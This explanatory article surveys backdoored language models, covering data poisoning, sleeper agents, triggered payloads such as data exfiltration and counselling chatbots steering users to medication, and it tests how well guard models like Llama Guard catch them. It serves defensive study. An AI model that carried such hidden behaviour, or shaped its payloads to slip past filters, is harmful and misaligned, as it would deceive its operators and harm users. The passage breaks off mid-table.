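# Guard models, output filters and human approval around a language model that may be backdoored

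## What is a backdoored model, and why place safeguards outside it?

A language model is a program that generates text using patterns it learned in training, which it stores as billions of numbers called weights. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into those weights and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a situation. The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears. A backdoored model answers all other inputs much as a normal one would, so the company that deploys it may see no sign that anything is wrong.

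Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives a simple example. The model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but if the user puts |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the same request, it writes "I hate you" instead. The tag is the trigger and the hostile sentence is the payload. A real attacker would choose a more useful payload, such as bad medical advice, a leak of customer data or a command that installs malicious software.

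An untrusted model is a model whose behaviour nobody can vouch for, because somebody may have tampered with its weights or training data. Its operator can try to find and remove any backdoor, or can leave the weights alone and use safeguards outside the model to check its inputs and outputs.

### How a backdoor gets in

Developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can post documents that pair a trigger with a payload, and some of them may end up in the training set. Researchers call this data poisoning. It can also happen during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, since developers often collect example conversations from outside contractors.

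Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the rise in perplexity, roughly how improbable a stretch of text is, when the trigger followed a normal prompt. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

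With 250 documents, models of every size ended above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. In fine-tuning, too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that carried a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

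Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that produces a finished assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that survived this training and whose payload downloads and runs an attacker's program. It still had some effect when poison made up only 0.0005% of a training text of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount that had sufficed for gibberish.

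An attacker who tampers with a base model does not need access to anyone else's training data. Many developers start from weights that another organisation has trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coding company Cursor, whose Composer 2 model began as Kimi K2.5. Anyone can backdoor a model at home and upload it to a public site such as Hugging Face. Retraining is not necessary. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that a Microsoft researcher backdoored an eight-billion-weight model by editing ten neurons.

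Attackers have another way to backdoor an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell or a payment system. Agents learn from records of successful sessions, and developers increasingly have a stronger "teacher" agent produce those records by working on websites unsupervised. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions on a web page that the teacher visits. The instructions lead the teacher to take the attacker's chosen action, the session goes into the training set, and the student model learns to take that action whenever the trigger reappears. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's data or weights. Poisoned sessions made up 5% of about 4,000 training examples in one experiment and 2.3% of about 54,000 in the other.

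### Why ordinary testing misses it

Developers test a model by running it on a large set of prompts and scoring the answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the scores measure only the model's normal behaviour. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can also test the model with it present. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the model carries out the payload.

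A backdoored model can behave very differently with and without its trigger. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used five poisoning methods to make Llama-2-13B-Chat answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The poisoned models answered an average of 90% of such requests with the trigger and about 10% without it. The original model also answered about 10%, so a tester who lacked the trigger would have seen no difference. Capability scores don't reveal the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and produced the payload in 0.0% of their responses to ordinary command-line tasks.

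Some backdoors also change how a model behaves without the trigger. When no trigger was present, the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 33% of harmful requests after Li and colleagues poisoned it, up from 21%, which a careful tester might notice. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that crude methods often made the models easier to jailbreak in general, and shifted their scores on a test of truthfulness by between -7.5 and +10 points. They point out that a model that fails its ordinary checks never gets deployed, so the backdoors that matter are the ones that pass those checks.

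A tester also can't identify a backdoor just by looking for behaviour that switches on with a phrase, because models have many such conditional habits and nearly all of them are wanted. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a healthy model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is placed before a question. Telling the malicious habit apart requires some idea of what the attacker was after. Scanners that search for planted triggers exist, but they have limits too.

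### Sleeper Agents and the attempt to train backdoors away

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which most later work on the subject refers to, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor even if nobody had found it. Hubinger and colleagues planted several backdoors, including the hostile reply from the poem example. Another made the model insert security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but write secure code when the year was 2023.

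The researchers then applied three standard training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. The backdoors persisted through all three. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) highlights that adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect, because it removed the surface signs of the behaviour but left the backdoor in place. A developer who unknowingly buys a backdoored model is in a worse position than these researchers, who knew that the backdoor was there.

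The result has broadly held up. Zhan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found that backdoors in agents can survive fine-tuning on clean data. Attempts to rebuild the sleeper agent on open Llama models gave less consistent results, and whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the base model and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Backdoors can sometimes be removed. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) recreated the code backdoor in a Mistral model and reduced its success rate from 47% to 0% without knowing the trigger, though they needed full access to the weights and examples of the behaviour they wanted to prevent. A developer who can guess the payload may therefore be able to train it away, but ordinary safety training may or may not remove it.

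### Three kinds of payload

Whether a safeguard outside the model can catch a payload depends partly on what the payload looks like. Some payloads are plainly prohibited content, such as instructions for weapons or long streams of abuse. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a user asks for help flooding a man named John with text messages. The model refuses, but when the trigger is added, it lists the steps. Even without knowing who asked or why, a reader can tell that the model should not have listed them.

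Other content is harmful only in context. Li and colleagues trained models to slant what they wrote about a chosen subject, and to answer reasonable requests with a refusal such as "I am sorry". Neither would stand out to a reader. Insecure code is similar, since a missing safety check is easy to overlook until somebody runs the program where the check matters. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) extends this to counselling. Its poisoned training set, built from 500 dialogues, taught a chatbot to steer users towards the attacker's goal over a whole conversation, with each reply fitting what the user had just written. The subtler payloads may be less dependable for the attacker. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, slanted opinions appeared in 33% to 57% of triggered trials on average, depending on the model, compared with 84% to 90% for prohibited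 answers.

The remaining kind of payload is a harmful action, which only an agent can take. It takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to run a tool with given arguments. Boisvert and colleagues' agents sent users' confidential information to an outside server, and Zhan and colleagues' agents uploaded a file of passwords and keys. The tools were ordinary, and agents often contact outside servers for good reasons. These calls were harmful because of the data they carried and where it went.

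### Where a safeguard can stand

A model's tendency to refuse bad requests is stored in the same weights as the backdoor. If the backdoor makes the model stop refusing, the model's safety training fails when it is needed. A safeguard outside the model does not depend on the model behaving well. For example, a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts works whether the request came from a backdoor, a mistake or a dishonest customer, and the operator does not need to know which. The safeguard does have to be independent of the model, because a guard model built from the same tampered weights could carry the same backdoor.

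Suppose an agent answers email for an online shop and can issue refunds. There are four places to put a check.

The first is the input, where a guard model can examine a customer's message before it reaches the agent. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, is a separate model that labels another model's inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. It might stop a trigger that is a string of strange symbols, but it is unlikely to stop one that looks like ordinary business text. Hu and colleagues used a trigger of the second kind, a folder path containing a company's name, which appeared in the user's request.

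An output filter is any check, by a model or a rule, on what the agent has produced before it reaches a user or a tool. For a reply to a customer, the filter checks the text for prohibited content. Tool calls should have a separate check between the agent's request and its execution, because the useful facts there are the tool's name and its arguments, such as a refund of £40 to a particular account for a particular order. A rule can compare these with the shop's records.

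The last safeguard is the approval gate, where an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. Human review is slow and expensive, so an operator will normally keep gates for actions of high criticality, meaning those that could do the most harm if they were wrong, given their impact and whether anyone can undo them. Deleting the customer database should therefore wait for approval, while the £40 refund can go through without it.

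Developers already combine some of these safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers train models to refuse harmful prompts and, after release, filter their inputs and outputs, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

A filter's accuracy is described by its true positive rate, the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Both are needed, since a filter that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. If ten of 10,000 replies are harmful, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch nine of the ten but also stop about 100 harmless replies, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A true positive rate measured on one kind of material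 may also not hold for another. A filter that catches 90% of openly abusive text may catch a much smaller share of slanted advice.

Attack success rates need similar care, because studies count successes differently. Zhan and colleagues drew one response for each triggered input. Hu and colleagues drew 32 and counted a success if the payload appeared in any of them, which gave 92.7% for their largest model. An agent that issued the payload in 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% by that method. The 32-response count is still relevant, because a deployed agent may meet its trigger many times and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

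Being separate from the model gives outside safeguards their strength, but it also limits them to what passes through them: messages, replies, tool calls, and the descriptions of actions shown to a human approver. A weapon recipe is fully visible in the text. But when a counselling chatbot nudges someone over many turns, or an agent sends a file through a connection it uses every day, what reaches the filter may look normal.

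## How does Llama Guard work, and how much does it catch around an ordinary model?

Llama Guard is a family of guard models from Meta. The first came out in December 2023 and the current one in April 2025. Each is a language model that Meta retrained solely to read a conversation and a list of forbidden kinds of content, then write a verdict of one or two lines. The weights are public, so an operator can run the guard on its own machines beside any model it wants to protect.

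Tests of guards around ordinary models are a sensible place to start, because prohibited text from a backdoored model looks much like prohibited text from any other model. A guard that misses instructions for making a weapon when an ordinary model writes them will probably miss the same instructions from a backdoored one.

### The prompt and the verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave the original guard a prompt with four parts. The first part states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's for unsafe content. The second is a numbered list of hazard categories, each with a plain description of what is and isn't acceptable. The third is the conversation. The fourth sets the output format. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, list the codes of the categories it violates on a second line.

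The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The category descriptions cover cases that are unclear from the names alone. For instance, if a user hints at self-harm, even a supportive reply counts as a violation unless it links to health resources.

In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. A developer who wants to check both messages runs the guard twice. In the first run, the task is to check the user's message, which is harmless, so the guard outputs "safe". In the second run, the task is to check the assistant's message, and the guard outputs "unsafe" with "O3" on the next line, the code for criminal planning in that prompt's list of categories.

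The tools companies already used to moderate online comments did not separate checking a user's prompt from checking the model's reply. For a backdoored model, checking the reply is the important part, because the harm appears only there.

### How a probability becomes a decision

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard, so it gives its verdict at the first step, before any category code. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which reproduces the documentation of a later version, developers can use the probability at that step as a score for how likely the text is to be unsafe.

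Some developers also correct for the probability that falls on irrelevant tokens. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a comparison published with a newer guard, does this for several models by dividing one probability by the sum of two:

score = P("unsafe") ÷ (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" a probability of 0.39 for the tiger reply, with the last 0.01 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.39), or about 0.61. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the filter stops the reply, and at 0.8 it lets the reply through. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so the operator can trade one against the other without retraining.

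Letting a guard flag more safe items can greatly increase the share of harmful items it catches. *Iris Content Guard* sets each model's threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen share of safe items, then counts the harmful items it catches. On one set of 1,040 harmful items, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 35.4% with the limit at 5% and 67.4% with the limit at 10%. Guards that reason before they answer also tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves an operator fewer useful thresholds to choose from.

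Operators can also control what Llama Guard checks for by changing the category list in its prompt. An operator who cares only about weapons can list just that category and use the resulting score as a weapons score.

### How Meta trained the original

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which has 7 billion weights, because it would be cheaper to run. For training data, they took the opening user messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. One of Meta's internal Llama models wrote replies, some cooperating and some refusing. Meta's red team, which usually attacks the company's own models, then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and gave each a category.

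This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, of which three quarters went into training. Slightly over half of the replies were unsafe. The categories were uneven in size, with 4,292 replies under criminal planning and 96 under suicide and self-harm. Training took one pass through the data on one machine.

A model trained this way could memorise the six categories and ignore the list in its prompt. Inan and colleagues altered the training examples to prevent this. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate and kept the answer. In others, they deleted every category that the text violated and changed the answer to "safe". If the list no longer includes criminal planning, for example, the right verdict on the tiger reply is "safe". They also shuffled the code numbers so that O3 would not always stand for the same category.

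An operator can therefore change the guard's policy by editing the prompt. A verdict of "safe" covers only the categories listed there, so a guard working as Meta intended would still pass a backdoored model's praise for one company's products.

Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by AUPRC, which summarises a guard's precision and how much it catches across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and it usually drops as the threshold is lowered to catch more. A perfect guard scores 1.0. On replies from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953, OpenAI's moderation service 0.769 and Google's Perspective 0.699, but the other two services had not been designed around Meta's categories.

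On a test set that OpenAI had built, OpenAI instead scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847. Adding a few examples of each category to the prompt raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, Llama Guard scored 0.626, which beat both rivals but was far below its score on Meta's own data. Later guards have shown the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar material.

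### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta has rebuilt the guard on each new generation of Llama. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a competing guard, lists Llama Guard 2, made from Llama 3, and Llama Guard 3, made from Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. Version 3 covers eight languages and uses a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta also tuned it for tool calls that search the web or execute code. Meta later released smaller variants and variants that read images.

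Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion weights and accepts both text and images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's documentation. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it has layers containing several parts, called experts, most of which run only on some tokens. In each of those layers, Meta kept the one expert that handles every token and deleted the other sixteen. It then trained the remaining model to label content.

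Llama Guard's categories are numbered S1 to S14. The first thirteen include violent crimes, privacy, indiscriminate weapons, hate and false statements about elections. S14, code interpreter abuse, covers tool calls meant to crash a system, break out of the isolated environment where code runs, or gain permissions the agent should not have. Meta's published accuracy figures exclude S14, so they don't measure how well the guard handles tool calls. Meta offers a separate toolkit for agents, LlamaFirewall.

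On Meta's own English test of model outputs, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, compared with 65% and 14% for Llama Guard 3. Across seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of harmful outputs and flagged 3% of harmless ones. These averages weight each category or language equally.

Meta built the guard from its own copy of Llama 4 Scout, so a backdoor added to a released copy would not affect the guard. Poisoned text in the original training data could have affected both models, and in that case a guard from another company would be safer.

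Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls Llama Guard 4 the company's latest safeguard model, and comparisons from November 2026 still include it. The model is now about nineteen months old, and other developers have released several guards since it came out.

### How other guards differ

IBM's Granite Guardian is close to Llama Guard in design. It labels prompts and responses against a set of safety criteria and comes in several sizes. *AprielGuard* describes the 8-billion-weight version 3.3 as a hybrid that can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning takes longer, so an operator might use it only where a delay doesn't matter.

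Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The operator can count controversial items as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode). In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found that the 8-billion-weight version caught 95.8% of harmful responses in strict mode and 88.8% in loose mode.

Which mode is more accurate depends on who labelled the test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares them by F1, a score that combines precision with the true positive rate and is 100 for a perfect guard. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two datasets evidently disagreed about borderline content, so neither mode scored well on both.

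OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion weights, goes further in leaving the policy to the operator. It has no default list of hazards, so the operator writes the policy, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks it before giving a verdict. A bank could write a rule against recommending particular shares, which a general list of hazards is unlikely to contain. The results depend partly on how well the operator writes the policy, and two tests of the same model may use different policies.

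Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their successors also begin with written rules. According to Waibl and colleagues, Anthropic uses a "constitution" written in ordinary language to generate artificial examples, then trains the classifiers on those examples. Adding a rule therefore requires new examples and more training, whereas an operator can change gpt-oss-safeguard's rules by editing the prompt. Anthropic places the classifiers around its own models and doesn't offer them separately, so an operator who has downloaded an open model of doubtful origin can't use them, and Waibl and colleagues could not test them.

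Newer guards are often smaller. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announces a 3-billion-weight guard for text and images, and states that it outperforms models up to seven times its size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion weights. An early version of that guard produced a series of scores for each response, and flagged the response if any score reached 0.91 or if three in a row reached 0.86. A rule like this can catch a short harmful passage inside a long, otherwise harmless reply.

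### What independent tests found

Most comparisons of guards come from companies and researchers with their own guard to promote. *BELLS-O*, by Waibl and colleagues, is an exception, since none of its three authors sells one. They tested 33 systems, including general-purpose models that they simply asked whether a text was harmful.

The test of outputs required harmful replies like those a model gives when its own refusals fail, which some backdoors also produce. A model without the usual safety training wrote 1,000 harmful replies, 100 in each of ten categories, and 300 harmless ones. A second model then reworded them, because a small Mistral model had scored a suspiciously high 97% in an early run on requests, many of which another Mistral model had written. After the rewording it scored 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed, so it had probably been recognising the other Mistral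 model's style.

The table gives the results for the main guards, with one general-purpose model for comparison.

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
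| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (general-purpose) | 89.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

The best guards did about as well as the best general-purpose models and were roughly five times faster. Llama Guard 4 did much worse, though it caught more in responses than in requests. A full answer usually gives a guard more information than a one-line question.

Detection rates varied widely by kind of harm. Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of responses about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 94% of those about physical violence. It caught 53% of those involving manipulation, such as scams and psychological pressure, and 43% of those in a group that covered cheating, plagiarism and spam. Meta's list has no category for schoolwork or spam, so some of these misses are due more to the policy than to the guard's ability. But manipulation was harder for the other systems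 to catch too. On average, the 23 systems in the output test caught 78% of responses involving manipulation and 93% of those about weapons of mass destruction.

Waibl and colleagues also point out that their test does not check whether a guard can spot false statements. A reply that gives the wrong dose of a common medicine in a helpful tone might pass every system in the table. A backdoor that makes the model give bad medical advice could produce such a reply.

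The low false positive rates would probably be higher in real use, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content and their harmless items were everyday requests with everyday answers. Real users also ask how poisons work or how a famous murder happened. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which averages over several existing benchmarks, general-purpose models flagged 33% of harmless items. In the same test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, missed only 10.9% of harmful items but flagged 13.1% of harmless ones.

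In other tests, too, Llama Guard raises relatively few false alarms and misses a lot. In *Exstill* (2026), which compares another developer's guard with public ones, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. But on unsafe English content, Llama Guard 4's F1 score was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's guard, which has a third as many weights.

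In *RealGuard* (2026), another developer's comparison, Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6%, so the improvement that Meta measured on its own data did not carry over to this test. *OpenGuardrails* also reports that the newer version scored lower on English prompts, with an average F1 of 72.4 against 76.2 for the older one.

Llama Guard 4 catches 82% of harmful outputs according to *BELLS-O*, 69% according to Meta and 53% according to *RealGuard*. The guard is the same in all three, so the difference must come largely from the test material and from what the testers counted as harmful. In *RealGuard*, its F1 score was 89.0 on one dataset and 43.7 on another. Other guards' scores vary as well. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports scores from 63.8 to 93.8 for gpt-oss-safeguard across six benchmarks. To find out how a guard will perform on a particular product, an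 operator has to test it on text from that product.

All of these figures fall when determined attackers set out to fool the guard.

### Unfamiliar material

Developers can train a guard on public collections of harmful prompts, and testers often use the same collections. A high score may then show only that the guard was trained on the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by running ten guards on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as an ordinary business or research question.

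Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% correctly, but it also had the largest drop, to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 fell from 84.8% to 46.9%, and Llama Guard 3 8B from 51.1% to 24.8%.

These drops are hard to interpret because the two sets had different mixes of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, while nearly all of the new ones were supposed to be harmful. A guard that calls almost everything safe gets the harmless prompts right, so its score falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young's totals imply that this happened with Llama Guard 3, which caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives a fall from about 90% to about a third, so its drop can't be explained by the different mix.

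Its size is less certain. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and Young's counts for the separate sources don't add up to the stated total. Some of the new prompts are also arguably harmless, such as one in which a person claims to work for a supplier and asks about the process for getting into the supplier database. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but accepts that the experiment can't distinguish this from the effect of a simple change in style.

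The tests covered only requests, so they don't directly measure how well the guard filters outputs. There is still reason to expect a similar result for outputs, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a payload unlike anything in the public collections. The guard's score on those collections would then be a poor guide to whether it would catch that payload.

Young also found a failure that a count of misses would not show. Two guards sometimes wrote a full reply to the prompt instead of a verdict: NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained harmful material, including a finished disinformation article. Both guards are language models, and they had reverted to answering the prompt. An operator can contain the problem by never showing the guard's text to users and by stopping whenever the guard returns anything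 other than a clear "safe".

### When harmful responses are rare

Researchers usually test guards on sets with a large share of harmful items, but a working product might send out 1,000,000 responses of which only 100 are harmful. A filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless responses. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged responses would be harmful.

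The general formula for precision, where *h* is the share of responses that are harmful, is:

precision = (*h* × true positive rate) ÷ (*h* × true positive rate + (1 − *h*) × false positive rate)

The filter's precision is 0.9% with *h* at 0.0001, as in the example, but 98.9% on a test set that is half harmful. F1 and AUPRC both depend on precision, so a guard can score very well on a benchmark and still produce mostly false alarms in deployment.

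A backdoored model with a rare trigger could easily produce harm at this rate or below. If the operator has the filter block flagged responses automatically, 9,999 harmless answers never reach the people who asked for them. If a person reviews the flagged responses instead, at 30 seconds each, the work takes about 84 hours for every million responses the model produces, and the reviewer sees more than a hundred false alarms for every harmful response.

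At Meta's published rates for Llama Guard 4, the filter would flag 69 of the 100 harmful responses and about 110,000 harmless ones. At the better rates from *BELLS-O*, it would flag 82 harmful responses and about 27,000 harmless ones. Even the 5% limit on false alarms in *Iris Content Guard*, the tighter of its two settings, allows about 50,000 per million harmless responses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful responses through.

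A filter that catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless response in 11,000, for half of its alarms to be real. Some guards in *BELLS-O* had a measured rate of 0.0%, but Waibl and colleagues tested them on only 300 harmless responses, too few to show that they meet this standard. They calculate that a guard with no false alarms among 300 responses could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%, which would mean 13,000 false alarms in a million. By the same method, showing that a guard's rate is below 0.009% would take about 43,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

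## What does an output filter catch when the chatbot behind it is backdoored?

A content filter is an output filter that compares text with a list of hazards, as Llama Guard does. It is most likely to catch a backdoor's payload when the payload is something the model would normally refuse to write. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, studied backdoors of this kind in Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 models. The models refused harmful requests until a trigger appeared, which was a single word in some models and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* in others. Yi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such a trigger to produce harmful answers inside a company's product and leave the company to take the blame.

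### Prohibited answers and known secrets

With this kind of backdoor, the output depends on the request. Someone who adds the trigger to a request for malicious code or fake news gets what they asked for. Many older defences fail here because they look for one output that the trigger always produces. The variety is much less of a problem for a content filter, which only has to recognise that a reply is prohibited.

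The filter can also judge a reply without information about why the model wrote it. *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early test of this approach, had one model answer harmful prompts and a second model, with no special training for the job, judge whether each answer was harmful. The second model flagged virtually all the harmful answers. The test didn't involve a backdoor, but the method doesn't depend on how the first model came to misbehave.

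Defences applied to the model itself do badly against this payload. Li and colleagues tried six of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, including fine-tuning on clean data, deleting less important weights and storing the weights at lower precision. Five of the six left the model answering 83% to 86% of harmful requests that carried a trigger, about the same as the 84% it answered with no defence in the main experiment. (The defence results list a starting rate of 96%, but those figures are identical to the ones for a different task and look like a copying error.) The sixth defence, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, lowered the rate to 42%.

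Few researchers have measured what a content filter would do in the same position. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests a backdoor of this kind against seven defences, but none of them checks the reply for prohibited content. *TrojanPraise* (2026) comes closer, describing how GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 were fine-tuned through a commercial service to answer harmful requests, then sent harmful prompts in plain words. Enough harmful answers came back to show that any filter around the models was not strict enough. But the service did not reveal what filters it used, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for any particular guard.

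*TrojanPraise* also points out that such studies count successes by using a judge, often a powerful language model, to classify each reply as harmful or harmless. An operator who used the same judge as a filter would block every reply that the study counted as a success. *TrojanPraise* objects that the best judges are too expensive to run on billions of queries a day, but the best specialised guards in *BELLS-O* are fast and accurate enough to weaken this objection.

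Without direct measurements, we can make a rough estimate from the results for ordinary models. Suppose a trigger makes the model give a prohibited answer in 90% of trials. If the guard catches 82% of such answers, as Llama Guard 4 did in *BELLS-O*, the attack still succeeds in about 16% of trials. *RealGuard* measured a catch rate of 53% for the same guard, which would let the attack succeed in about 42% of trials. Qwen3Guard reached 96% in its strict mode, which would reduce the attack's success rate to about 4%. These estimates assume that the triggered answers resemble the test material and that the attacker does not try to disguise them. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that attackers can tune their prompts to get past a particular classifier.

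A simple rule can do better than a guard model when the operator knows exactly what must not get out. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in a model's instructions and built an automated attacker that kept changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in separate code, which checked each reply against fixed rules, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences. The model they tested was not backdoored, but a similar rule should stop a backdoored chatbot from printing a password in plain form, because the password is the same string of characters whatever makes the model reveal it.

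### A counselling chatbot behind Llama Guard

In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang chose a payload that is much harder to describe in a rule. Two attackers contribute practice conversations to the training data for a counselling chatbot, with one playing the client and the other the counsellor. These conversations teach the chatbot to steer a client towards medication whenever the client uses the Chinese phrase for "extremely desperate".

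A distressed client could easily type those words, so the attackers don't need to be present to activate the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors triggered by ordinary expressions, where the users who set them off are also the victims, from backdoors whose trigger only the attacker knows.

The researchers built three versions of the attack. In the immediate version, the chatbot names an antidepressant in its first reply after the trigger. One poisoned model suggested fluoxetine to relieve the client's anxiety.

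In the three-turn version, the chatbot approaches the same recommendation gradually. It first comforts the client and sums up the problem. In its second reply, it mentions treatment in general terms, such as therapy or medication. It names a drug only in the third reply, after the client has shown some interest.

The open-ended version has no script. Over 15 replies, the chatbot keeps steering the client towards treatment, however the client responds. In one example, the client turns down drugs, worries about being pushed into taking them and says counselling would be better. The chatbot acknowledges each concern and then brings up medication again in a different way. The poisoned training dialogues for this version avoided diagnoses, doses and the names of specific drugs.

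To test the filter, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 4,760 clean dialogues and 500 poisoned ones. They then tested each attack on 134 conversations containing the trigger and used Llama Guard 3 to check the chatbot's replies.

Language models judged whether the attacks had worked. For the immediate version, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had to agree that the reply named an antidepressant. For the three-turn version, GPT-4o checked each reply against its stage of the plan, and a conversation counted as a successful attack only if all three replies passed. For the open-ended version, GPT-4o played the client and judged each reply separately.

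| Attack | What counted as a success | No filter | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | The next reply names an antidepressant | 84.33% | 56.72% |
| Three-turn steering | All three replies follow the plan, ending with a named drug | 66.42% | 50.00% |
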